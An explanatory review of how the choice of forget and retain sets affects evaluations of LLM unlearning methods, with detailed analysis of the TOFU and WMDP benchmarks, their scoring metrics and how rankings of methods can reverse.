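# How the choice of forget and retain sets shapes conclusions about unlearning methods

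## What forget sets and retain sets are and how a test uses them

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen data or knowledge from a trained model while leaving its other abilities intact. Most current work concerns large language models, which memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it when prompted.

Privacy law supplied the first motive for unlearning. European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but if a company has already trained a model on the data, deleting its files does not remove what the model learned. Copyright owners want something similar for their text. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, cite newspapers' lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, and a fine of 15 million euros that Italy's data protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later set aside.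 Safety is a different motive, because the developer wants a model that cannot help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, regardless of which documents it learned this from.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, think the safety case should not be called unlearning at all. They would keep that word for requests that name a precise piece of the training data and use terms such as "suppression" or "editing" for the rest. Most of the literature calls all of it unlearning, but the distinction matters for anyone building a test. When a newspaper asks a company to remove its articles, the request specifies what to forget. A request to forget bomb-making is much less specific, so somebody has to decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of ordinary chemistry too. "Forget Stephen King" could mean the facts of King's life, the novels, quotations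 from them, or discussion of the film versions.

### The retrained model

Suppose a company trained a model on a dataset and must now remove part of it. The model before any removal is the original model. The natural yardstick is the model that the company would have had if the disputed part had never been there: a retrained model, trained from scratch on everything else. Training involves chance, so the same data can yield many slightly different models. Unlearning is exact, in the definition that Yoon and colleagues defend, when the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as retrained models. Approximate unlearning asks only for closeness:

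$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ is the retrained model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of each over the randomness in the procedure, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. The distance can compare the models' weights or their answers.

Without a retrained model, a tester does not know what score an unlearned model should get. A model that was not trained on a person's biography can still guess some of it, so the right score on questions about that person is usually above zero. A model that refuses every such question scores zero and seems to have forgotten more, but it behaves differently from a model that was not trained on the data.

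However, retrained language models are rare, because a full training run costs too much to repeat for each request and outside researchers seldom have the original training data. A 2021 scheme called SISA reduced the computation needed for retraining by splitting the data into shards and training a separate sub-model on each, so that a deletion meant retraining only the sub-models that had used the deleted data. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge such schemes rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and far more storage. Such schemes also don't help with a model already trained in the usual way.

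Some tests avoid the problem by adding the knowledge to the model first. TOFU, a test about invented authors, and MUSE, a test on news articles and books, start by training an existing model further on the text in question. Repeating that short extra training without the text to be forgotten takes little compute and produces a retrained model for comparison. WMDP, a multiple-choice exam on hazardous knowledge, and RWKU, a test about 200 real famous people, start from ordinary published models and have no such retrained model.

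Without that standard, researchers mostly use a looser goal. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that the model should no longer memorise the content to be forgotten "while preserving all other content". Nobody can check all other content, so a tester picks some questions about what should be gone and some about what should remain, and the verdict on a method depends on that choice.

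### Four objects under two names

The phrases "forget set" and "retain set" mean different things in different papers. For Yoon and colleagues, the forget set is part of the original training data and the retain set is the rest. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (Pal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), both are texts that a researcher gives to an unlearning method, and the retain set is typically unrelated to the target. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrases for lists of test questions. Each usage is reasonable, but a reader moving between the papers can easily mistake a statement about training text for one about test questions.

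Four names keep these things apart.

| | Used to change the model | Used to grade the model |
|---|---|---|
| What should go | forget corpus | forget questions |
| What should stay | retain corpus | retain questions |

An unlearning method uses the forget corpus to remove the target knowledge and the retain corpus to preserve the model's other abilities. The test then uses forget questions to check whether the target knowledge is gone and retain questions to check whether other knowledge survived. "Forget set" and "retain set" can cover both the corpora and the questions when the difference between them does not matter.

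RWKU shows how much the four can differ. The benchmark supplies famous people as targets and questions about them, but *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) notes that it models a situation in which neither the forget corpus nor the retain corpus is available. According to *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026), RWKU does provide text about each target to serve as a forget corpus, but anyone who wants a retain corpus has to build one. That paper used Wikipedia passages about 50 of the 200 people as the forget corpus and passages about 50 others on the list as the retain corpus. The forget questions concerned the 50 people to be forgotten, and the retain questions concerned their "neighbours", meaning related subjects that the update was supposed to leave alone. People were therefore included in the retain corpus because they were on the same list as the targets,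 whereas the subjects of the retain questions were chosen because they were related to the targets.

Researchers can use other text even when a benchmark supplies its own. On WMDP, the same paper used WikiText, a collection of general Wikipedia articles, as its retain corpus. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), also tested on WMDP, used general biology papers and general computer science passages, which are much closer to the hazardous material. A difference between the two papers' WMDP results could come from the methods or from the retain corpora, and a reader can't tell which from the scores alone.

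Changing the retain corpus produces a different model, because the method trains on that corpus, whereas changing the retain questions only changes how the same model is measured. The same holds for the forget corpus and forget questions. Benchmarks also differ in how closely the forget corpus is linked to the model's original training data. Thaker and colleagues distinguish tests whose forget corpus is known to have been in that data (TOFU), tests where it may or may not have been (WMDP), and tests whose target is a topic rather than any particular training data (RWKU). The weaker the link, the more the person running the test has to decide what "forgetting" means.

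### How methods use the two corpora

Most methods that change a model's weights fit one formula, which Pal and colleagues write as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\ell_f(y\mid x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell_r(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $D_f$ is the forget corpus and $D_r$ is the retain corpus. Each item in a corpus is a prompt $x$ with its continuation $y$. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has moved away from the forget corpus, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when the model still handles the retain corpus well. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss.

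The formula does not include the test questions. If a fact is in neither corpus, no term directly trains the model to forget or keep it, so whether it survives depends on how the update happens to spread through the model. This is why a larger $\lambda$ cannot make up for a retain corpus that omits what the tester cares about. Raising $\lambda$ also does not always help. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment on TOFU in which raising the weight on the retain loss at first improved both forgetting and general performance but, past some point, made forgetting worse.

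The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The descriptions below follow the formulas that *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) collects for its shared software library.

Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to make each next word of the forget corpus less likely, the reverse of ordinary training. It uses no retain corpus, and it tends to severely damage unrelated abilities if it runs for long. Gradient difference runs gradient ascent on the forget corpus and ordinary training on the retain corpus at the same time.

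Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, treats each passage of the forget corpus as an answer that the model should come to disprefer. It measures progress by the ratio $r$ between the passage's probability under the current model and its probability under the original model. Working out the gradient of the NPO loss shows that each passage gets the same push as in gradient ascent, multiplied by

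$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that the researcher picks. At the start $r=1$ and the factor is 1, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. With $\beta=0.5$, a passage that has become a hundred times less likely gets a factor of about 0.18. The method therefore eases off on text that the model has already lost, which delays the collapse that gradient ascent causes. Researchers usually add ordinary training on the retain corpus.

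Like NPO, SimNPO eases off as the model forgets a passage, but it doesn't compare the model with the original. Instead, it uses the average probability per word-piece of the forget passage, so that long passages don't count as forgotten merely because they are long. It uses the retain corpus the same way NPO does.

At one chosen layer, representation misdirection unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's activations on the forget corpus towards a fixed random direction, which leaves later layers with little usable information. It keeps activations on the retain corpus close to those of the original model. Xu and colleagues point out that this protects the benign activations that the researcher sampled, and that protection beyond them depends on the retain corpus.

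For each position in the forget corpus, UNDIAL takes the original model's scores for the possible next word-pieces, subtracts a fixed amount from the score of the correct one, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities. Training on the retain corpus is again ordinary.

Refusal training teaches the model to respond to prompts in the forget corpus with answers such as "I don't know." A variant also teaches the model to prefer the refusal to the original answer. Both versions train the model in the ordinary way on the retain corpus, which is the only part of the procedure that shows it which questions it should still answer.

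### The tests that the field relies on

Comparisons between these methods rely heavily on a few benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024, taken from a public reading list, and found that 82% evaluated their methods with forget and retain questions. Almost half used at least one of five benchmarks: TOFU, WMDP, a test on the Harry Potter books, a collection of easily extracted training passages called TDEC, and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers. Papers that used at least one of the five received about 80% of all citations to the surveyed work. A reading list reflects its curators' tastes, as Thaker and colleagues acknowledge, so these percentages describe the visible literature and may not hold for all unlearning research.

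They are also two years old, and more benchmarks are now available. Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to August 2026, list fifteen representative ones, including several that deliberately mix content to forget with content to keep. But according to *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026), TOFU, MUSE and WMDP dominate current evaluation. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, from the same month, compares twelve methods on those three, and *Forget What Comes Next*, from November, also uses all three. TOFU and WMDP have remained prominent since 2024 and MUSE has joined them, while the other three favourites of 2024 have become less prominent.

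Relying on so few benchmarks would do little harm if researchers treated each one as one sample among many. The WMDP paper warned that testing on its benchmark alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", but Thaker and colleagues found papers that did so anyway. When most researchers train on the same few corpora and test with the same few sets of questions, any quirk in those questions affects what they all believe about which methods work.

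### How a ranking reverses

Rankings of unlearning methods are known to be fragile. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning runs for each, and combined the results into a single score. One component measured how little knowledge of the forgotten authors remained in the model, with higher values meaning less knowledge. The retrained model, whose training data excluded those authors, scored 0.31, and SimNPO nearly matched it at 0.32. Gradient difference scored 0.97, far higher than would be expected from a model that had simply never been trained on those authors.

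That result can count as a success or a failure, depending on what else the score includes. Dorna and colleagues also measured privacy, by checking how closely each unlearned model matched the retrained model under attacks that try to detect which texts a model was trained on. SimNPO ranked first and gradient difference last, at 0.009, when the score included privacy, but gradient difference ranked first, at 0.87, when it didn't.

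That reversal came from the scoring rule. The choice of retain questions can also cause a reversal, even when the scoring rule stays fixed. Suppose a developer has to remove what a model knows about a novelist's private life. Two methods, A and B, each produce an unlearned model. The tester has 100 forget questions about the private life and two candidate lists of 100 retain questions each. One list covers general knowledge, such as capitals, chemistry and sport. The other covers the novelist's published books, publisher and home town. The score is the average of the percentage of forget questions answered wrongly and the percentage of retain questions answered correctly.

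| | Forget questions wrong | General knowledge right | Surroundings right | Score with general knowledge | Score with surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 80 | 80 | 45 | 45 |
| Method A | 90 | 78 | 40 | 84 | 65 |
| Method B | 80 | 74 | 70 | 77 | 75 |

Method A wins by seven points when the retain questions test general knowledge, but method B wins by ten when they test facts about the novelist's surroundings. The models and the forget questions were the same in both comparisons. Method A had halved the number of right answers about the surroundings, from 80 to 40, though nobody had asked to remove those facts. This is over-forgetting, and questions about capitals and chemistry are too distantly related to the lost facts to detect it.

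A paper would recommend A if it used the first list and B if it used the second, with correct arithmetic in both cases. The retain corpus could also change the result. If the developer had included text about the novelist's published books in the retain corpus for method A, training would have produced a different model, which might have scored 70 instead of 40 in the surroundings column.

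## Fictional authors: forget sets that can be told apart by name

*TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) tests whether a language model can forget fictional people. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) wanted to imitate, under controlled conditions, the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them. They invented 200 authors, taught a model about all of them, and then used unlearning methods to try to remove a few.

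### How TOFU is built

GPT-4 wrote the fictional authors' lives. For each author, the researchers specified details such as birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and the parents' occupations, supplied words from real book titles, and asked for 20 questions with answers. They chose this detailed prompt after a looser one produced 50 authors who were mostly born between 1970 and 1980 and whose book titles often included "echoes" or "shadows". The final prompt also told GPT-4 to put the author's full name in every question, but some questions describe an author whose name appears only in the answer.

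The researchers then fine-tuned two small published models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 question-answer pairs for five passes. Llama-2-7B's score on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.36 to 0.98. This fine-tuned model is the original model in TOFU, which an unlearning method has to change.

TOFU comes with three forget sets, which contain all the pairs about 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total). The pairs about the remaining authors make up the retain set. To get a retrained model, the researchers started again from the published model and fine-tuned it on the retain set only.

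The forget questions are the same ones that appear in the forget corpus. The retain questions cover the remaining invented authors, real authors and general world facts. TOFU measures the model on each of these three groups in three ways (the probability of the right answer, ROUGE, and the truth ratio explained below). The harmonic mean of the nine numbers is called "model utility", and it falls close to zero if any one of them does.

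With invented facts, producing the retrained model takes little compute. Dorna and colleagues, who added newer Llama models to TOFU, report a 15-minute turnaround for an experiment on the smallest one. Researchers also know exactly where the model learned the target facts, because they all came from one source, though it saw them several times. Facts about a real person may be scattered over thousands of web pages that nobody can list. Maini and colleagues checked that the fictional authors were new to the published model. On the forget questions, their statistical test did not distinguish it from models fine-tuned without those authors.

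### The forget-quality score

TOFU's main measure of forgetting does not look at what the model writes. For each forget question, it compares the probability of the true answer with the probabilities of five false ones. If the question is which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in, the true answer is historical fiction and a false answer has the same form but names romance. The comparison uses a reworded true answer, because fine-tuning can inflate the probability of the exact sentence the model was trained on. The truth ratio is

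$$R=\frac{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}P(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ is the reworded true answer, the $\hat a_i$ are the false answers, and the exponents correct for length. A low ratio means that the model prefers the truth.

The tester computes this ratio for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model, and compares the two collections with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of each model's ratios that fall below each possible value, and $D$ is the largest difference between the two shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as $D$ if both collections had come from the same distribution. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference between the unlearned model and one that was never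 trained on the authors.

The truth ratio itself is a good signal of whether a model was trained on the facts to be forgotten. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with the facts about the forget-set authors and 30 without, then checked how well twelve measures separated the two groups. A slightly altered truth ratio did best, scoring 0.95, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

The p-value is harder to interpret. For $n$ forget questions it is roughly

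$$p\approx 2\,e^{-nD^2}$$

an approximation that *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives and that follows from the formulas in the TOFU paper. The number of questions is in the exponent, so the same gap gets very different scores on the three splits.

| Split | Forget questions | p-value for a gap of 0.20 | Gap at which p falls to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.12 |
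| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.09 |

A method can thus pass on the 1% split and fail badly on the 10% split while being equally far from the retrained model on both. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) also says that forget quality measures how detectable a difference is, not how large it is, and reports that every method it tested did worse on the 5% split than on the 1% split.

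Lizzo and Heck count any p-value above 0.1 as strong forgetting. That is a defensible threshold, though passing it means only that the test did not detect a difference. Ranking methods by how far they exceed it is much less defensible. On the 10% split, Maini and colleagues' original model had a p-value of about $2\times10^{-19}$, corresponding to a gap of about 0.33. A method that narrows the gap from 0.33 to 0.09 closes most of it but raises the p-value only to 0.1. Narrowing it further, to 0.05, raises the p-value to about 0.7. On a chart with a linear scale, most of the visible difference between methods therefore comes from this last, smaller reduction.

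The scores on the 1% split are also coarse, because with 40 questions the gap can only change in steps of 1/40. Gaps of 4/40, 5/40, 6/40 and 7/40 give p-values of about 0.99, 0.92, 0.77 and 0.58. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports 0.77 for its method on one model and 0.92 on a larger one, a difference of one step. Retrained models vary by as much among themselves. Maini and colleagues compared models that had all been trained without the authors in question and got p-values from 0.77 to 0.99.

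A broken model can also pass the test. If it produces gibberish, it may assign about equally low probabilities to true and false answers, as a model never trained on the author would. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this and use model utility to detect such models. In the gated-activation paper's results on the 1% split, only one competing method passed the usual threshold of 0.05, and it did so with a 3-billion-parameter model that had largely stopped producing coherent text.

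None of the four methods in the TOFU paper passed that threshold on the 1% split. Some passed it on the larger splits, but the resulting models were no longer usable.

### A filter that searches for names

Thaker, Hu and colleagues got near-perfect results on TOFU without unlearning anything. They left the model unchanged and added a filter that searches each question and answer for the full name of any author on the forget list. If the filter finds one, it replaces the answer with "I'm sorry, I can't answer that."

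| Split | Forget questions refused | Retain questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 100% |

The filter missed just one pair, which gives only the author's last name. It did not affect questions about real authors or world facts, since none of them mentions an invented author.

The filter works because nearly every question-answer pair GPT-4 wrote contains one author's full name, and no author is in both the forget and retain sets. An earlier version by Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, searched only the answers and caught 100%, 94% and 92% of forget questions. They also tried language models as filters, giving them the list of names and asking whether an answer was about any of those people. GPT-4 did well, but the much weaker Llama-2-7B flagged so many answers that on the 5%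 split only 10% of the retain questions still got a correct reply. Plain text search was more reliable than either model. Instructing the original model to behave as if it had unlearned the authors had no effect.

The filter experiment shows that a system can refuse nearly all of TOFU's forget questions and answer all of its retain questions while its weights still contain every fact about the forgotten authors. Refusal rates and retain accuracy on TOFU are therefore weak evidence that a method has removed knowledge. Even a method that changes the weights could teach a model to react to the 20 names without removing the facts about those authors. The filter experiment cannot show whether any particular method does this.

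The result does not show that a name filter would work for a real deletion request. Real people share names, go by nicknames, and come up in questions that describe them without naming them. The filter would also delete the whole answer to a question about both a forgotten and a retained author. Thaker, Hu and colleagues present the filter as a warning about the benchmark and expect name search to be much less reliable in practice.

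A serious objection is that the filter fails TOFU's own criterion, which is that an unlearned model should behave like the retrained model. A retrained model does not refuse questions about an author it has never seen, and typically makes something up. The filter also gives zero probability to any answer containing the author's name, true or false, so the truth ratio becomes zero divided by zero and forget quality cannot be computed. Both Thaker papers acknowledge that a fixed refusal doesn't match a retrained model.

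The objection is right about the score, so it would be wrong to say that the filter "solves" TOFU. But it applies less to papers that mainly report refusals, accuracy or ROUGE, because the filter looks perfect on those measures. It also leaves open whether matching the retrained model is the right goal. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues argue that someone who can only send questions to a deployed model has no retrained model to compare it with, so they would learn little from a mismatch. A company answering a deletion request may also well prefer a refusal to an invented biography of the person who made the request.

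Yu and colleagues write that a model that refuses TOFU's forget questions gets a high forget-quality score. This is false for the filter, but it can be true for a model trained to refuse. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, trained a TOFU model to refuse questions about a single author. Its ROUGE score on that author fell from 0.98 to 0.01, and its forget quality rose from 0.03 to 0.30, well above 0.1. But it picked the true answer over the false ones 52% of the time, compared with 66% before. The test used only 20 questions about the author, too few to detect that much of the knowledge remained.

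A larger p-value can also mislead in other ways. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that most methods improved markedly on forget quality. The researchers then measured the probability that other models assigned to answers written by one retrained model. Retrained models that differed only in their random seed assigned these answers high probability, while the unlearned models assigned them much lower probability. The unlearned models had become similar to a retrained model in their truth ratios, but not in what they would write.

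### Injected facts and pretrained facts

Data about TOFU's fictional authors enters the model in a brief fine-tuning at the end of training. A real person's data usually enters during pretraining, the long first stage, mixed with all the other data. Maini and colleagues list this difference as a limitation they accepted in exchange for control. If late additions are easier to remove, TOFU makes unlearning methods look better than they are.

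The evidence so far mostly suggests that fictional authors are easier to unlearn than real people. In experiments on Llama-2-7B, Ma and colleagues found that people and other entities introduced by fine-tuning were more vulnerable to unlearning than those the model knew from pretraining.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the deleted facts to see whether they would recover the others. One set of facts consisted of random birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. After two of the unlearning methods, one of them gradient difference, the model recovered less than 35% of the birthdays it was not retrained on. Recovery was still high after RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activations. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they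 tested only one fine-tuned dataset and left open whether this holds generally.

The most direct comparison comes from models that take both images and text. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) paired real faces with synthetic people and real landmarks with fictitious ones, and taught the models the made-up subjects by fine-tuning. They then ran NPO with identical settings on the real and made-up subjects. In both models they tested, performance on the made-up subjects collapsed within the first pass over the forget corpus, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly.

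They also give a theoretical reason. Suppose that the model's score on the target has to fall by an amount $\gamma$. If the target came from fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning and lose nothing that the model knew at that point. If it came from pretraining, there is no such earlier version, and under their assumptions the loss on other knowledge is at least

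$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}>0$$

where $\mu$, $K$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants that describe the model and the data. The free way out does not quite exist in TOFU, because going back to the earlier weights would delete the 180 or more authors that the model is supposed to keep. And the second half of the argument is only as good as its assumptions. Still, it fits the experiments, and it gives a reason to expect more damage to neighbouring knowledge when the target is a real person.

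The size of the difference for text-only models is still uncertain, and RMU's result on the birthdays suggests that it may depend on the method. For now, a failure on TOFU is more informative than a success, because a method that can't remove invented authors is unlikely to do better on real ones, while a method that succeeds may still fail on facts from pretraining.

### What later synthetic benchmarks changed

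Later work fixed several of TOFU's weaknesses. Dorna and colleagues tested with paraphrased questions because they were concerned that testing on the training questions rewards overfitting. They also used the original procedure to generate more invented authors and kept them out of training, so testers can check whether an attacker can still tell forgotten authors from ones the model never saw.

Other benchmarks changed the material. PISTOL adds relationships between the invented entities, so researchers can study how removing one entity affects those connected to it. KnowUndo combines synthetic author profiles with books to cover copyright as well as privacy. LUME uses synthetic novels and sensitive biographical details, along with material about real people. It tests models on several tasks and checks whether an attacker can tell that a particular text was in the training data.

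All three still teach the model the target material by fine-tuning before asking it to forget. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) object in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that this does not reflect a deployed model, in which the facts to be forgotten are entangled with existing knowledge. They built a benchmark around real events that models already know about, such as the Challenger disaster, but gave up having a retrained model that takes little compute to produce.

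K-Bench, the benchmark by Yu and colleagues, also uses synthetic data but changes where the tester looks for it. It gives an AI agent made-up personal details, such as a date of birth, and places each one in the model's weights, in its prompt or in a store of documents that the agent can search. The tester then reads the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, as well as its final answer. When the detail was in the prompt or the document store, the agent leaked it on 22% to 86% of queries. TOFU does not test this setting. When the detail was in the weights, none of twenty published methods demonstrably removed it, even though the evidence suggests that injected facts like these are easier to remove.

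## Hazardous-knowledge tests: forget corpora that differ from the exam questions

TOFU tests forgetting with the same question-answer pairs that make up its forget corpus. A test of dangerous knowledge can't work that way, because the relevant facts have no single source and a public exam on the most dangerous ones would help an attacker. Such tests usually use an exam on less sensitive knowledge and a separate collection of text for the unlearning method to train on.

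The best-known test of this kind is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the test and RMU, the method that scrambles a model's activations on the forget corpus.

### The exam and the corpora

The exam has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Academics and technical consultants worked out how an attacker might proceed in each field, then wrote questions about what the attacker would need to know. To avoid the most sensitive knowledge, they asked about earlier steps, neighbouring topics and components. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and experts removed any they still considered sensitive. The first release had 4,157 questions, so some older results are not comparable with newer ones.

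This rests on dividing knowledge into three levels. Basic science should survive unlearning. The exam tests expert knowledge that stops just short of a weapon, and a method should remove it. The exam omits instructions for the weapon itself, but the hope is that a model without the expert knowledge can't supply them either.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Forget questions | 1,273 | 1,987 |
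| Forget corpus | Research papers that the question writers used | Passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, found by keyword search |
| Retain corpus supplied | General biology papers | General computing text |
| Retain corpus used for RMU | WikiText | WikiText |
| Retain questions | MMLU | MMLU |

To build the cybersecurity corpus, Li and colleagues had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content and kept those rated 9 or higher. The remaining 408 exam questions are about chemistry, where Li and colleagues did not try unlearning because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability.

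They also left their own retain corpora unused and instead used WikiText, a collection of general Wikipedia articles, because RMU worked better when the retain corpus was unlike the forget corpus. They attributed this to similar text reteaching the model the hazardous material. They published their biology and computing retain corpora for others to try. The retain questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that researchers use to measure general knowledge.

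Anyone who reads a low WMDP score as a sign of safety assumes that a model which fails these questions can't give real help towards a weapon. Using the score to judge an unlearning method also requires assuming that the forget corpus covers the knowledge the questions test.

### From the exam to the real hazard

Li and colleagues checked whether WMDP is a proxy for more dangerous knowledge by using 122 biology questions they had removed while building the exam because they were too sensitive to publish. They tested Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these questions before and after unlearning with RMU. Both times, the model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, and they concluded that WMDP is a reasonable proxy.

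The private questions came from the same writers in the same format, so the agreement shows only that forgetting carries over to somewhat more sensitive questions of the same type. With only 122 questions, chance alone can move a score by eight or nine points either way. There was no similar check for cybersecurity.

Answering questions is also different from giving useful help. Li and colleagues say that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They are more confident that a model with a low score probably lacks the necessary knowledge. That holds only if the knowledge is gone, rather than just hidden in this question format. Their warning about "a false sense of model safety" applies here, since an attacker can ask in another way.

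### From the forget corpus to the exam

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the exam the forget corpora cover. A question counted as covered if the corpus contained at least one content word of seven or more characters from its correct answer. This was true of 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions.

The way Li and colleagues gathered the text probably explains most of this gap. The biology corpus contains papers that the question writers drew on, whereas the cybersecurity corpus came from a keyword search on related topics. Many cybersecurity questions also have answers that no document could contain. According to the WMDP paper, about 44% of the cybersecurity questions require the model to work out the answer from program code or network traffic.

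A matching word can appear in a passage that doesn't teach the answer. Hu and colleagues read the first five cybersecurity matches and judged that in four of them a common word happened to occur in an unrelated passage. From this they estimate that the corpus teaches only 10–15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five cases are far too few for such an estimate. One real match in five is compatible with a true share of real matches anywhere from about 1% to 70%, so the corpus could teach almost none of the questions or as many as a third. They call 46.1% an upper bound, but the search can also miss answers that the corpus explains, because it counts any answer made up entirely of short words as absent. They did not inspect any biology matches, so 92.9% may be too high as well.

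Even so, the figures show why a sound method can look weak. Suppose a method removes exactly what the forget corpus teaches and nothing else. If the model knew the covered and uncovered questions equally well, and now guesses wherever it has lost the answer, its expected score is

$$a' = a - c\,(a-25)$$

where $a$ is the original accuracy in per cent, $c$ is the share of questions that the corpus covers, and 25 is the score from guessing among four options. Zephyr-7B's original scores give these results:

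| | Original score | Assumed coverage | Score after perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.7 | 92.9% | 28 |
| Cybersecurity, all keyword matches | 44.0 | 46.1% | 35 |
| Cybersecurity, Hu and colleagues' estimate | 44.0 | 15% | 41 |

A perfect method would thus bring the biology score close to chance but might lower the cybersecurity score by only three points, which a reader would mistake for failure. The drop would be even smaller if the model had also learned some of the same facts from other documents. Hu and colleagues' method, SHRED, makes the most surprising words in the forget corpus less likely and leaves the rest alone. It lowered the cybersecurity score by about three to five points unless they trained the model so hard that its general knowledge collapsed. They therefore treat WMDP as outside the method's scope. They have an obvious interest in blaming the benchmark,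 but the arithmetic supports them if the task is to remove the content of particular documents.

Li and colleagues set a different task, which was to remove "an entire distribution of hazardous knowledge given limited samples", so they did not let methods train on the exam questions. On that view, a forget corpus that covers only part of the exam is a fair test of generalisation, and a method that removes only what the corpus covers has failed. Both views are coherent, but the same score of 41 is poor on this view and almost perfect on the other.

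RMU lowered the cybersecurity score to 28.2, well below the score that removing the corpus alone would produce. It may have generalised from the samples to the rest of the hazardous knowledge, as Li and colleagues intended, or it may have disrupted the model's handling of computer security in general. Several results point to disruption. The model's score on MMLU's computer security questions fell from 65% to 45%. Thaker, Hu and colleagues found that RMU models also failed on harmless questions when a term common in the forget corpus replaced one of the wrong options. Pal and colleagues found that a small part of a forget corpus can give the same measured result as the whole, which would also fit disruption, since a small sample is enough to identify the field to disrupt.

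In perhaps their most telling experiment, Li and colleagues ran RMU on another 7-billion-parameter model, Mistral-7B, and then trained it in the ordinary way on the cybersecurity forget corpus. Its exam score recovered. If that corpus contains only a minority of the answers, most of the recovered answers must still have been in the model's weights after RMU. Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU may obscure knowledge more than remove it. They designed it for companies that keep their weights private and can run unlearning as the last step before release, so that nobody outside can retrain the model without restriction afterwards.

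Whether that is good enough depends on the attacker. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) argues that stopping a model from reproducing text may be enough for copyright, but that hazardous knowledge must be removed entirely because a determined attacker may get hold of the weights. It also argues that WMDP and similar benchmarks are good at showing whether a model has stopped expressing knowledge but can't certify that the knowledge is gone.

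### What the MMLU average hides

RMU is known for greatly lowering WMDP scores while hardly lowering MMLU scores. The Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark* described RMU's predecessor as a method that "removes hazardous knowledge, while retaining general model capabilities". That description fits the overall MMLU scores but not the scores in the subjects closest to the knowledge being removed.

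| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU overall | College biology | Virology | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 58.1 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 72.6 | 88.9 | 57.2 | 84.0 |
| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7 | 70.6 | 84.0 | 22.3 | 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 | 68.2 | 82.6 | 50.0 | 80.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 34.0 | 67.1 | 81.3 | 34.3 | 58.0 |

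Zephyr-7B's overall score fell by one point, while its virology score halved to about chance level. The overall score changed little because virology is only one of 57 subjects. If all subjects counted equally, a 26.5-point drop in one would lower the average by less than half a point. A method could therefore erase knowledge of every subject closely related to the hazardous one and still appear to have preserved general knowledge.

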